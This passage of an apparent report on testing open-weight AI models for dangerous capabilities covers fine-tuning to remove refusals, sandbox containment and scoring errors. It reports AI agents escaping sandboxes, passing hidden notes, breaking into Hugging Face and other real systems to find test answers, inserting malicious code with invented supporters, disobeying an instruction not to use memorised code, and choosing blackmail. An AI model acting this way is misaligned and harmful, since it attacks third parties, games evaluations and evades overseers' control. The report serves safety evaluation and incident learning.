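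OpenAI had also roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's original training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found no substantial difference in biology scores. Casper and colleagues cite other projects in which filtering did reduce knowledge related to biological weapons, so the outcome seems to depend on how a developer filters the data. A developer's statement that it filtered the data can't replace a test of the finished model.

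#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions. They then tested it on five simulated networks and on harder professional challenges that weren't in its training.

The extra training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

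Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as waiting too long for slow commands, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches. Other methods, including training on examples of successful attacks and having the model choose between several possible next steps, added four percentage points at most.

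Allowing repeated attempts was one possible way to raise scores. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but it would seriously deter someone trying to stay hidden in a live system.

These cyber results are now out of date as a guide to open-weight models in general. In 2025, further training couldn't make up for gpt-oss's poor use of time and tools. Newer models are much better at long tasks, as Kimi K3's 17 steps on The Last Ones show, so specialist training might improve them more than it improved gpt-oss.

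#### How far the results go

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for the open-weight models they compared it with, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. This made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. If they had given the other models the same training, the danger gpt-oss added would probably have looked even smaller.

Other weaknesses could have made the model look less dangerous than it is. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the cyber practice included no real, previously unknown flaws. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might gain something by putting the filtered-out biology documents back into training.

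OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them, and the company released it partly on that basis. The researchers also warned against judging each release only by the risk it adds, because a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, could push open-weight AI past a dangerous level without any one release appearing responsible.

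### What METR's review could check

OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, to review its method before the release. METR read an early draft, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, then suggested improvements. OpenAI accepted only those it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not run its own tests or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

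METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented in its table and considered one more only partly addressed.

Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, and retested all the models. It also added the practice material on mistakes in laboratory procedures after METR asked for training closer to that test. METR had focused on ProtocolQA because o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using.

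This makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The conclusion that gpt-oss was safe to release therefore depended partly on where OpenAI set that threshold.

METR couldn't check that line. It asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Outsiders could improve the measurement but couldn't examine the rule OpenAI used to decide whether the result counted as High.

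METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed one reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. An outsider who downloads the weights after release can publish without anyone's approval, but is too late to influence that release.

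### Few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. The other nine developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, did not mention such tests, although some may have run them. Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

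That description of the field may no longer hold, because Thinking Machines Lab reports a similar study of its model Inkling. The company published Inkling's full weights in July 2026 and offered fine-tuning through its own service, Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Since the company promotes Inkling as a model for customers to adapt, testing only the unmodified version would miss much of its intended use.

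Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling and a smaller version in three ways. It ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful requests in text, images and audio. It gave four outside organisations early access: Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, the safety research group FAR.AI tested weapons-related and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. It also fine-tuned the model to find the worst it could do. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

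Inkling's assessment covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study, and outsiders tested the model itself before release. OpenAI worked with an outside group, SecureBio, on some of its biology tests, but METR and the other reviewers reviewed its method. Both companies mainly asked what their model would add to the open-weight models already available. As those models improve, more dangerous releases become acceptable by this standard, which is the gradual drift Wallace and colleagues warned about. Thinking Machines Lab says a finding of no advance is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether easy customisation could make harmful abilities more usable.

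*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, is a partial third example. The developers checked by hand whether the model, including versions with refusals removed, could help with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They compared the answers with what a shallow web search would turn up. Two Swiss security organisations also tested the model's offensive cyber abilities. These tests are less demanding than training a model to be dangerous, but including versions without refusals avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

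At the other extreme, The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Most of the public evidence about that model's dangerous abilities comes from outsiders who tested it after release.

### Measuring what refusals hide

FAR.AI has tried to make part of this work routine. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between versions with and without safeguards. The free software measures the dangerous capability of both versions, how often each refuses, and whether the altered one still writes coherently, since a model that no longer refuses but produces nonsense would pose little danger.

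Dombrowski and colleagues applied the toolkit to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and measured their knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The gap grew with model size. Removing a small model's safeguards changes little because the model has little dangerous knowledge, whereas a large model may have a great deal that its safeguards normally keep out of its answers.

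Relying on refusal tests is a problem because two models can refuse the same share of harmful requests and still differ greatly in what an attacker would get from them. Testing models without getting past their refusals is also likely to understate the danger most for the most capable ones.

The toolkit has its own limits. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are well behind current open-weight models, so the sizes of the gaps found in them don't carry over to newer models. Removing refusals exposes only what a model already knows, whereas OpenAI also added specialist training. Casper and colleagues list further problems with this toolkit and a similar one, including that results vary with the tester's settings and that both leave out many ways of altering a model.

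### Stronger tests in more hands

Making elicitation easier would help outsiders do some of the work that developers leave undone. SaferAI needed no special access to show how much GLM-5.2's score depended on its budget. In OpenAI's biology tests, the cheaper steps produced most of the gain. Outsiders can't match a training run costing a million dollars or more, but they can often get much better results than the default settings give.

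Those defaults, such as the message limit in DeepMind's hacking suite, are a weakness of easy testing. If easier tools mainly produce low scores that people mistake for evidence of safety, they could leave people worse informed than fewer but more careful tests would.

Tool makers could reduce the problem by changing what a standard run reports. The tool could run each task with both a small and a large budget, and count refusals separately from failed attempts. Similarly, METR asked OpenAI for graphs of how scores changed with computing time. If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the tester knows that the model can do more. If it has levelled off, a low score is better evidence of a real limit, although different tools might still raise it.

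None of those changes requires altering the model. They may be enough for many cybersecurity tests, since gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's. Budgets and tools matter more in cybersecurity than removing refusals.

When a model does refuse, a tester who wants to measure its full ability has to use a version that doesn't. Serious attempts to draw out that ability then leave a more dangerous model on the tester's computer. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned weights private and described its method only in outline, but a hobbyist might upload the altered model so that others can check the results, or store it on a poorly protected machine.

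How much this matters depends on what the tester has changed. Thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, so one more private copy adds little risk. A model with extra training in a dangerous field matters more, because it may be able to do things that no public model can. Wallace and colleagues note that training for an innocent purpose can have the same effect, since a model that gets better at defensive security or laboratory work may also get better at causing harm.

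There is a good case, then, for including large budgets, better tools and clear counts of refusals in every free harness. Specialist training to make a model more dangerous should be left to groups that can protect the weights, and ready-made tools for this training would mostly help people who couldn't otherwise do it. The Safety Gap Toolkit falls between the two, because it gives outsiders a measurement that most developers don't publish but also leaves anyone who runs it with a model that has no safeguards.

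## Keeping the test contained

A hacking test can cause harm while it is running. The tester tells a model to break into a machine, gives it tools to do so and often removes the filters that normally block such work. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may attack someone else's computers. Question-and-answer tests such as WMDP don't carry this risk, because the model can only write an answer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says cyber tests are unusually prone to such accidents because they favour models that keep trying and look for ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Good elicitation adds to the danger, since a large token budget also gives a model more time to find a way out of the sandbox.

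### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of 898 software flaws, to measure how well its models could attack software and determine what safeguards they would need. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release it. OpenAI ran both models without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work.

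According to OpenAI's technical report, the test containers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected service inside OpenAI's network that downloaded software packages for them. Many containers used the same login for this service.

The first signs of trouble came weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began using the package service to leave notes for one another, and some reached the internet through it. One internal team noticed, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the security holes it had found and restarted its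 cyber tests on 7 July.

The next day, agents found new ways to pass notes and reach the internet. Some reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login details that people had accidentally published online, and previously unknown software flaws, to enter the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

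Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials (passwords and access keys), but no tampering with public models. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, informed the police and used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack.

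On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later updated that announcement to add that the models had also used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services.

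#### Why it happened and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames impossible tasks. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the exchange.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

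OpenAI shut down the research model and changed how it runs risky tests:

- High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- High-risk tests can't reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Some can use a store of saved web pages.
- Monitors must read the reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
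- After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The last change deals directly with the mistake of 27 June, when staff had the right information and let the run continue.

### Accidents with an open connection

OpenAI's models had to defeat a sandbox. In several other accidents in 2026, the models already had internet access.

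After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The runs used an environment built by the security firm Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, but the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise, at least at first. One fictional target had the same name as a real website.

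The two organisations Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes all four to tests built by the same partner.

UK AISI had an accident of its own after deliberately leaving internet access on so that models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a real attacker. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

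The misbehaviour began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Such access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

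A further report from Anthropic, published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour in both evaluations and everyday internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action on real websites:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
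- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on Claude's browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. The loss may be small for some tests, as browsing rarely helped gpt-oss with OpenAI's hacking challenges, but a newer model might make better use of the web. UK AISI is building controls that allow some connections and block others. Such controls take skill to set up, so a newcomer is better off keeping the model offline and reporting that it had no internet access.

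### What containment requires and what Inspect supplies

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sets out three separate decisions for testers: which tools to give the model, how strongly to isolate it from the host machine, and what to let it reach over the network. The free software helps with all three but leaves much to the user.

| What a contained test needs | What Inspect supplies | What the tester has to do |
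|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Containers, plug-ins for virtual machines, and a block on changing the tester's own files | Choose strong enough isolation and install security updates |
| No credentials within reach | A harness that runs outside the sandbox | Keep passwords and keys out of anything copied or shared into it |
| Limited network access | No network in the set-up that Inspect generates | Check every custom set-up |
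| Live monitoring | Logs, and an optional plug-in that lets an AI assistant watch | Decide what is out of bounds and arrange for someone or something to notice |
| A way to stop | Limits on a run's length, and a command that clears leftover containers | Decide when to stop, and be available to do it |
| Someone to notify | Nothing | Find a contact at the affected organisation or service |

The network setting is the easiest one to get wrong. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Inspect, explains that if a test has no custom set-up file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. A custom file replaces those settings, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. A test with an attacking machine and a victim machine needs a custom file because the two have to reach each other. Realistic hacking tests therefore lose Inspect's safest default unless the custom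 file includes an equivalent restriction. Docker can provide one by creating an internal network, which connects the machines only to each other.

A sealed container also doesn't restrict code that runs outside it. Inspect's web search tool runs outside the sandbox, and tools the tester writes may too. A tester could switch off the container's network, add web search to improve the model's score, and wrongly assume the model was still offline.

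Containers also offer less protection than they seem to, because they share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there can expose the whole machine. The institute warns that a capable model may gain full control of its container, and offers a virtual-machine plug-in called Proxmox for high-risk tests. A virtual machine is harder to break out of because it has its own operating system, but it can't make up for a badly protected network connection. In OpenAI's incident, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then reached the internet through the package service.

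Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs begin. A hobbyist is unlikely to do this properly, but two of Anthropic's other requests need little expertise. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment. If such a description is wrong, as it was in Irregular's tests, the model may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

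People who test open-weight models can also run the model on the same computer as the test and disconnect that computer from the network, which most testers of closed models can't do. Anthropic's rules allow one outside connection, to the server that runs the model, and this setup doesn't need it. Inspect has a setting for machines without internet access, which uses container images that the tester has already downloaded. Working offline is practical for smaller models, but most people would have to rent machines to run something the size of Kimi K3, and a rented machine needs a network connection.

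### Would amateurs do worse than laboratories?

Amateurs have less help when something goes wrong. UK AISI had a security team to spot strange traffic and people with the authority to stop every run. A hobbyist who leaves a test running overnight might learn of a problem only when somebody complains. The test may also run on a computer that stores the hobbyist's passwords and shares a network with the household's other devices.

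Amateurs who run downloaded weights also don't have a hosting company's safeguards, though they can add their own. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in Irregular's tests.

Still, the professionals' record in 2026 suggests that expertise is not enough to keep a test contained. OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. Anthropic took months to find some of its incidents, and UK AISI chose to leave internet access on. The professionals' advantage was clearer after they discovered the problem, when they could investigate, contact the victims and publish what had happened.

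#### Weaker models

Amateurs' tests may be easier to contain because the open-weight models they can download are weaker than the laboratories' unreleased ones. This difference matters most when the sandbox is sound. OpenAI's models escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws, which probably takes more skill than most open-weight models have. The gap may not last, as OpenAI expects open models to "soon reach comparable capabilities".

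A weaker model can do a lot of damage if the connection is already open. In the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, Claude used basic methods such as trying weak passwords. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so they have probably caught up with that model.

Models also differ in how often they go beyond the task. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. A hobbyist can't infer from these rates how often Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would do so.

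#### Smaller runs

Hobbyists also run far fewer tests. DeepMind's hacking suite consists of 130 attempts. If each had the same chance of an accident as the runs in Anthropic's first search (six in 141,006), there would be about one accident for every 180 times somebody ran the suite. But Anthropic's total includes runs that only might have had internet access, so the rate may be much higher when the connection is definitely open. In UK AISI's test, which had open internet and a hard task, there were ten accidents in 122 runs.

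Small runs do offer one protection. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries across many separate tests, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. Models have little chance to share discoveries when a hobbyist runs a few containers without a shared service. The benefit for society is less certain, because encouraging easy testing would mean many more hobbyists, and their small risks would add up.

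#### What the known accidents show

Independent testers such as UK AISI and Irregular have had accidents, but both are professional organisations and the models were closed. None of the accidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed came from an amateur testing an open-weight model. This is only weak evidence that amateurs are safe, because some victims of Anthropic's incidents noticed nothing, and Anthropic found the break-ins only by searching its stored transcripts. An amateur might never search their transcripts, and might not want to publish the result.

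One detail of the OpenAI incident is more relevant to the worry about careless outsiders. Somebody was running a copy of CyberGym on the cloud service Modal without requiring a login. OpenAI's agents found it, took control of it and used it as a base for part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't identify the owner, who may have been a professional. A badly protected set-up can help an attack on someone else even if the owner's own test goes as planned.

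The strongest reason to worry about amateurs is that they may not realise a test is connected to the internet. Tool makers could reduce this risk by having the harness try to reach the internet from inside each container before a hacking test starts. If it connects, the harness would stop unless the tester overrides the warning. The check wouldn't stop a model capable of escaping a sealed sandbox, but it could have caught the open connection in Irregular's environment, which two specialist companies had missed.

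## Checking that the score is right

A test can finish safely and still produce a wrong score, even when the tester is honest and has a large enough computing budget. A filter may block the questions, the model may have memorised the answers, or the scorer may mark the model's answers wrongly. The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or the tester may mistake luck for a real difference. The harness still prints a score in all these cases, but most of these faults leave traces in the logs.

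### Blank answers

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 is an example of easy testing, in which one person used Inspect to run public tests with mostly default settings. For comparison, Agarwal ran some of the same tests on three other models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 26.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. A reader who saw only this score would think Claude knew almost no biology.

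A filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and each counted as a wrong answer. Claude got about 336 of the remaining 516 right, or 65.1%. That figure is more informative, but it covers only the questions the filter let through, and the blocked ones may have been harder or easier. Agarwal's margin of error for it is also too narrow. The audit gives a range of 62.4% to 67.7%, which would be right for 1,273 answers, but the range for 516 is about 61% to 69%.

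The same fault could have made Kimi K3's score far too low. Moonshot's service returned blanks for 93.1% of the biology questions, so a tester who marked blanks as wrong would have reported a score of at most 6.9%, compared with 88.9% in the audit.

Blank answers suggest that a filter stepped in, because a model that refuses normally writes a sentence or two. A tester can count the blanks in the log and then send some of the same questions to another host. The second check also catches filters that return a polite refusal that looks as if the model wrote it.

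Agarwal's comparison between hosts has a weakness, though, because the reasoning setting changed along with the filter. The runs through Moonshot had reasoning switched on, which means the model worked through each problem in writing before answering. The runs on the official weights, hosted by the company Together, had it switched off.

| What Agarwal measured in Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Official weights on Together, reasoning off |
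|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The blank answers to the harmless prompts suggest that the filter caused the change there. The changes in blackmail, honesty and persuasion are harder to explain. Agarwal attributes the changes in blackmail and honesty to reasoning, but the filter could also have contributed. A third run using the official weights, with reasoning on and no filter, could separate the effects of reasoning from those of the filter.

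Agarwal is open about many of the audit's limits. He warns that neither set-up shows the worst Kimi K3 can do, and he reports both sets of results instead of a single score. He also traces 104 errors in the honesty test to a crash in the harness. He published the logs of the three comparison models' biology answers, so anyone can check them question by question. Kimi K3's biology logs are missing, although the report's summary says all logs are public, so nobody can check the 88.9% in the same way.

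### Remembered answers

Unlike filters, which make a model look weaker than it is, memory can make it look stronger. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers at Irregular found signs of this in GLM-5.3. They planted bugs in open-source code, asked the model to find them, and reviewed successful runs with the help of an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the runs they reviewed, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to its success.

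Memorization helps models find planted bugs because popular open-source code is in their training data. A model that has memorized the original version of a file can look for differences between it and the version in the test. This doesn't work for most undiscovered bugs in real software, because the memorized version already contains the bug. A high score on planted bugs may therefore overstate how well a model would find undiscovered ones.

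In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported something the model had already found, so it would be wrong to conclude that four in five successes were false. To learn how many successes depended on memory, a tester would need to repeat the work on code the model could not have seen.

Using remembered code broke no rules in those tests. In a separate set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. A scorer that checked only the answers would have passed those runs.

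Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the remembered code is stored in the model's weights. Testers can detect it by checking the transcript for long passages that match public code the model never opened. They can also write new code for the test, or rename and rearrange old code so that it no longer matches the original. If the score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on memory.

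Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none in Irregular's earlier testing. These results are harder to compare with those of closed models. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but the tests were not identical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model is also more likely to complete an attack at least once if it has more attempts, so the count of three means little unless the report gives the number of attempts.

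### Wrong marks

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that scorers in cybersecurity tests usually look for a crash or a flag and ignore how the model produced it. This makes scoring quick and consistent, but a model that finds the flag in a forgotten file gets the same mark as one that breaks in. The guide suggests automated transcript reviews to confirm that the model exploited the flaw.

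False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose a model fails all 410 attempts at a hard task, and the scorer wrongly passes one failure in 50. The tester will report about eight successes for a model that had none. Eight transcripts don't take long to read, so a tester who gets a surprising result on a hard test can check every success by hand.

It's better to test the scorer before the run. Z.ai did this while training GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It used AI agents to grade the model's training tasks, and counted a grader's verdict only if that grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched task and an unfinished one. Outside testers could do something similar with ready-made tests. In DeepMind's faulty password challenge, for example, a tester who followed the instructions and submitted the password hash would have seen the scorer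 reject it.

Some results have no flag to check, so testers use a language model as the judge. Agarwal used two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to decide whether Kimi K3 had written that it was in a test. Agarwal then read 100 of the transcripts without looking at the judges' verdicts.

| Who marked the 100 transcripts | Share in which Kimi K3 said it was in a test |
|---|---|
| Agarwal, by hand | 100% |
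| GPT-5.4 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% |
| Both judges, counting only cases where they agreed | 69% |

Any of these figures could have been reported as the main result. The judges' errors all went in the same direction, and Agarwal blames a setting that cut the transcripts to 6,000 characters, which left out some of the evidence. The 20-point difference between the judges was a sign that at least one of them was unreliable.

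Agarwal's check also could not measure how often the judges would raise a false alarm, only how often they missed a case, because Kimi K3 mentioned the test in all 100 transcripts. Measuring false alarms requires transcripts in which the right answer is "no".

### Differences that could be luck

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos in 56. AsiaOne reports these results as 12% and 14%, which suggests a small lead for Mythos.

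The standard error shows how much a gap like this tends to vary by chance. For two success rates, it is the square root of the sum of each rate's variance:

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

The gap is about 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 95% range for the true difference, roughly two standard errors in each direction, runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos. The test doesn't show which model is better, nor does it show that they are equal, because a 6-point lead would be large when both models succeed so rarely.

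Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every attempt as independent, although the models tried the same bugs repeatedly. A model that doesn't understand a bug will often fail on it again for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 41 bugs with ten attempts at each, and that results on the same bug had a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 410 attempts would be equivalent to about 75 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to about 5.5 points. Comparing the two models bug by bug could recover some of the lost precision, because bugs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

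A score of zero needs a margin of error too. In the US and British governments' assessment, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The formula above would give a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be before 41 failures became very unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the chance of failing every time is (1 − *p*)⁴¹. The exact two-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

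1 − 0.025^(1/41) ≈ 0.086

A score of 0 out of 41 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.6%, or roughly one task in 12. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would get that score about one time in eight. The 8.6% bound applies only to similar tasks with the same tools and budget.

CAISI reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can finish it, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%.

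Good elicitation can also inflate the score through luck, because testers try several set-ups and keep the best. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the same 20 tasks, and each prompt has a 50% chance of success on every task. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 67% on average. The tester can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

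Readers can do many of these calculations themselves if the tester gives the number of tasks, attempts and successes. A percentage without those numbers is a warning sign, and so is a ranking based on a gap of one or two points.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and so seem less capable than it is, or it might look for a way to cheat and so seem more capable. In tests of behaviour, it might also act more carefully than it does in real use.

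In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed a model each transcript and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a real need or measured a model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model at 0.89 would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

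An earlier method used the same questions for every model, and Li and colleagues found that this could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. They therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best questions for each model. For four models, they also tested the chosen questions on transcripts they had held back, which guards against picking questions that did well by luck.

The source of the real-use transcripts also mattered. Every judge model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, so the mix of writers could change the ranking. In one experiment, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

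A high score doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what a model can recognise when prompted, not what it thinks of unprompted or acts on. Agarwal's results for Kimi K3 also show no simple link between mentioning a test and behaviour. On the official weights, the model mentioned being tested in 98% of runs of a murder scenario and never chose the harmful action. It mentioned being tested in 91% of blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them.

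In a hacking test, it's often impractical to hide from the model that it's being tested, since the instructions ask for a flag. It's more useful to check whether the model tried. Its written reasoning may contain a plan to fail or a search for published answers, but finding neither proves little. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behavior didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested.

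Open-weight models allow a stronger check because researchers can examine their internal activity. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers detected evaluation awareness inside open models, and others in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered that awareness. Outsiders can't do this with closed models. The work takes much more skill than running a ready-made test, so for now it is a job for specialists, but they don't need the developer's permission.

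### Whether professionals avoid these faults

Professionals can often avoid filters, mainly because they have better access, but Agarwal had to work with whatever the filter let through. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI treated refusals as evidence about safeguards and found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. Reporting refusals separately prevents readers from mistaking a blocked question for a lack of knowledge.

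Access doesn't solve the other problems. CSIS notes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Any points they earned that way would have been weak evidence that they could do the tasks.

Professional comparisons can also mislead when models score close to the maximum on a test. Epoch AI explains that this happened on many of the first tests used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, and it hid how much better Mythos Preview was at building attacks. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap.

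Professionals have more time and more colleagues to review the results. Irregular's researchers learned how much GLM-5.3 relied on memory by examining runs that had already passed. Amateurs can do this on a smaller scale. If a fault affects one success in ten, a tester who reads 20 successes chosen at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one faulty one, although they still have to recognise it.

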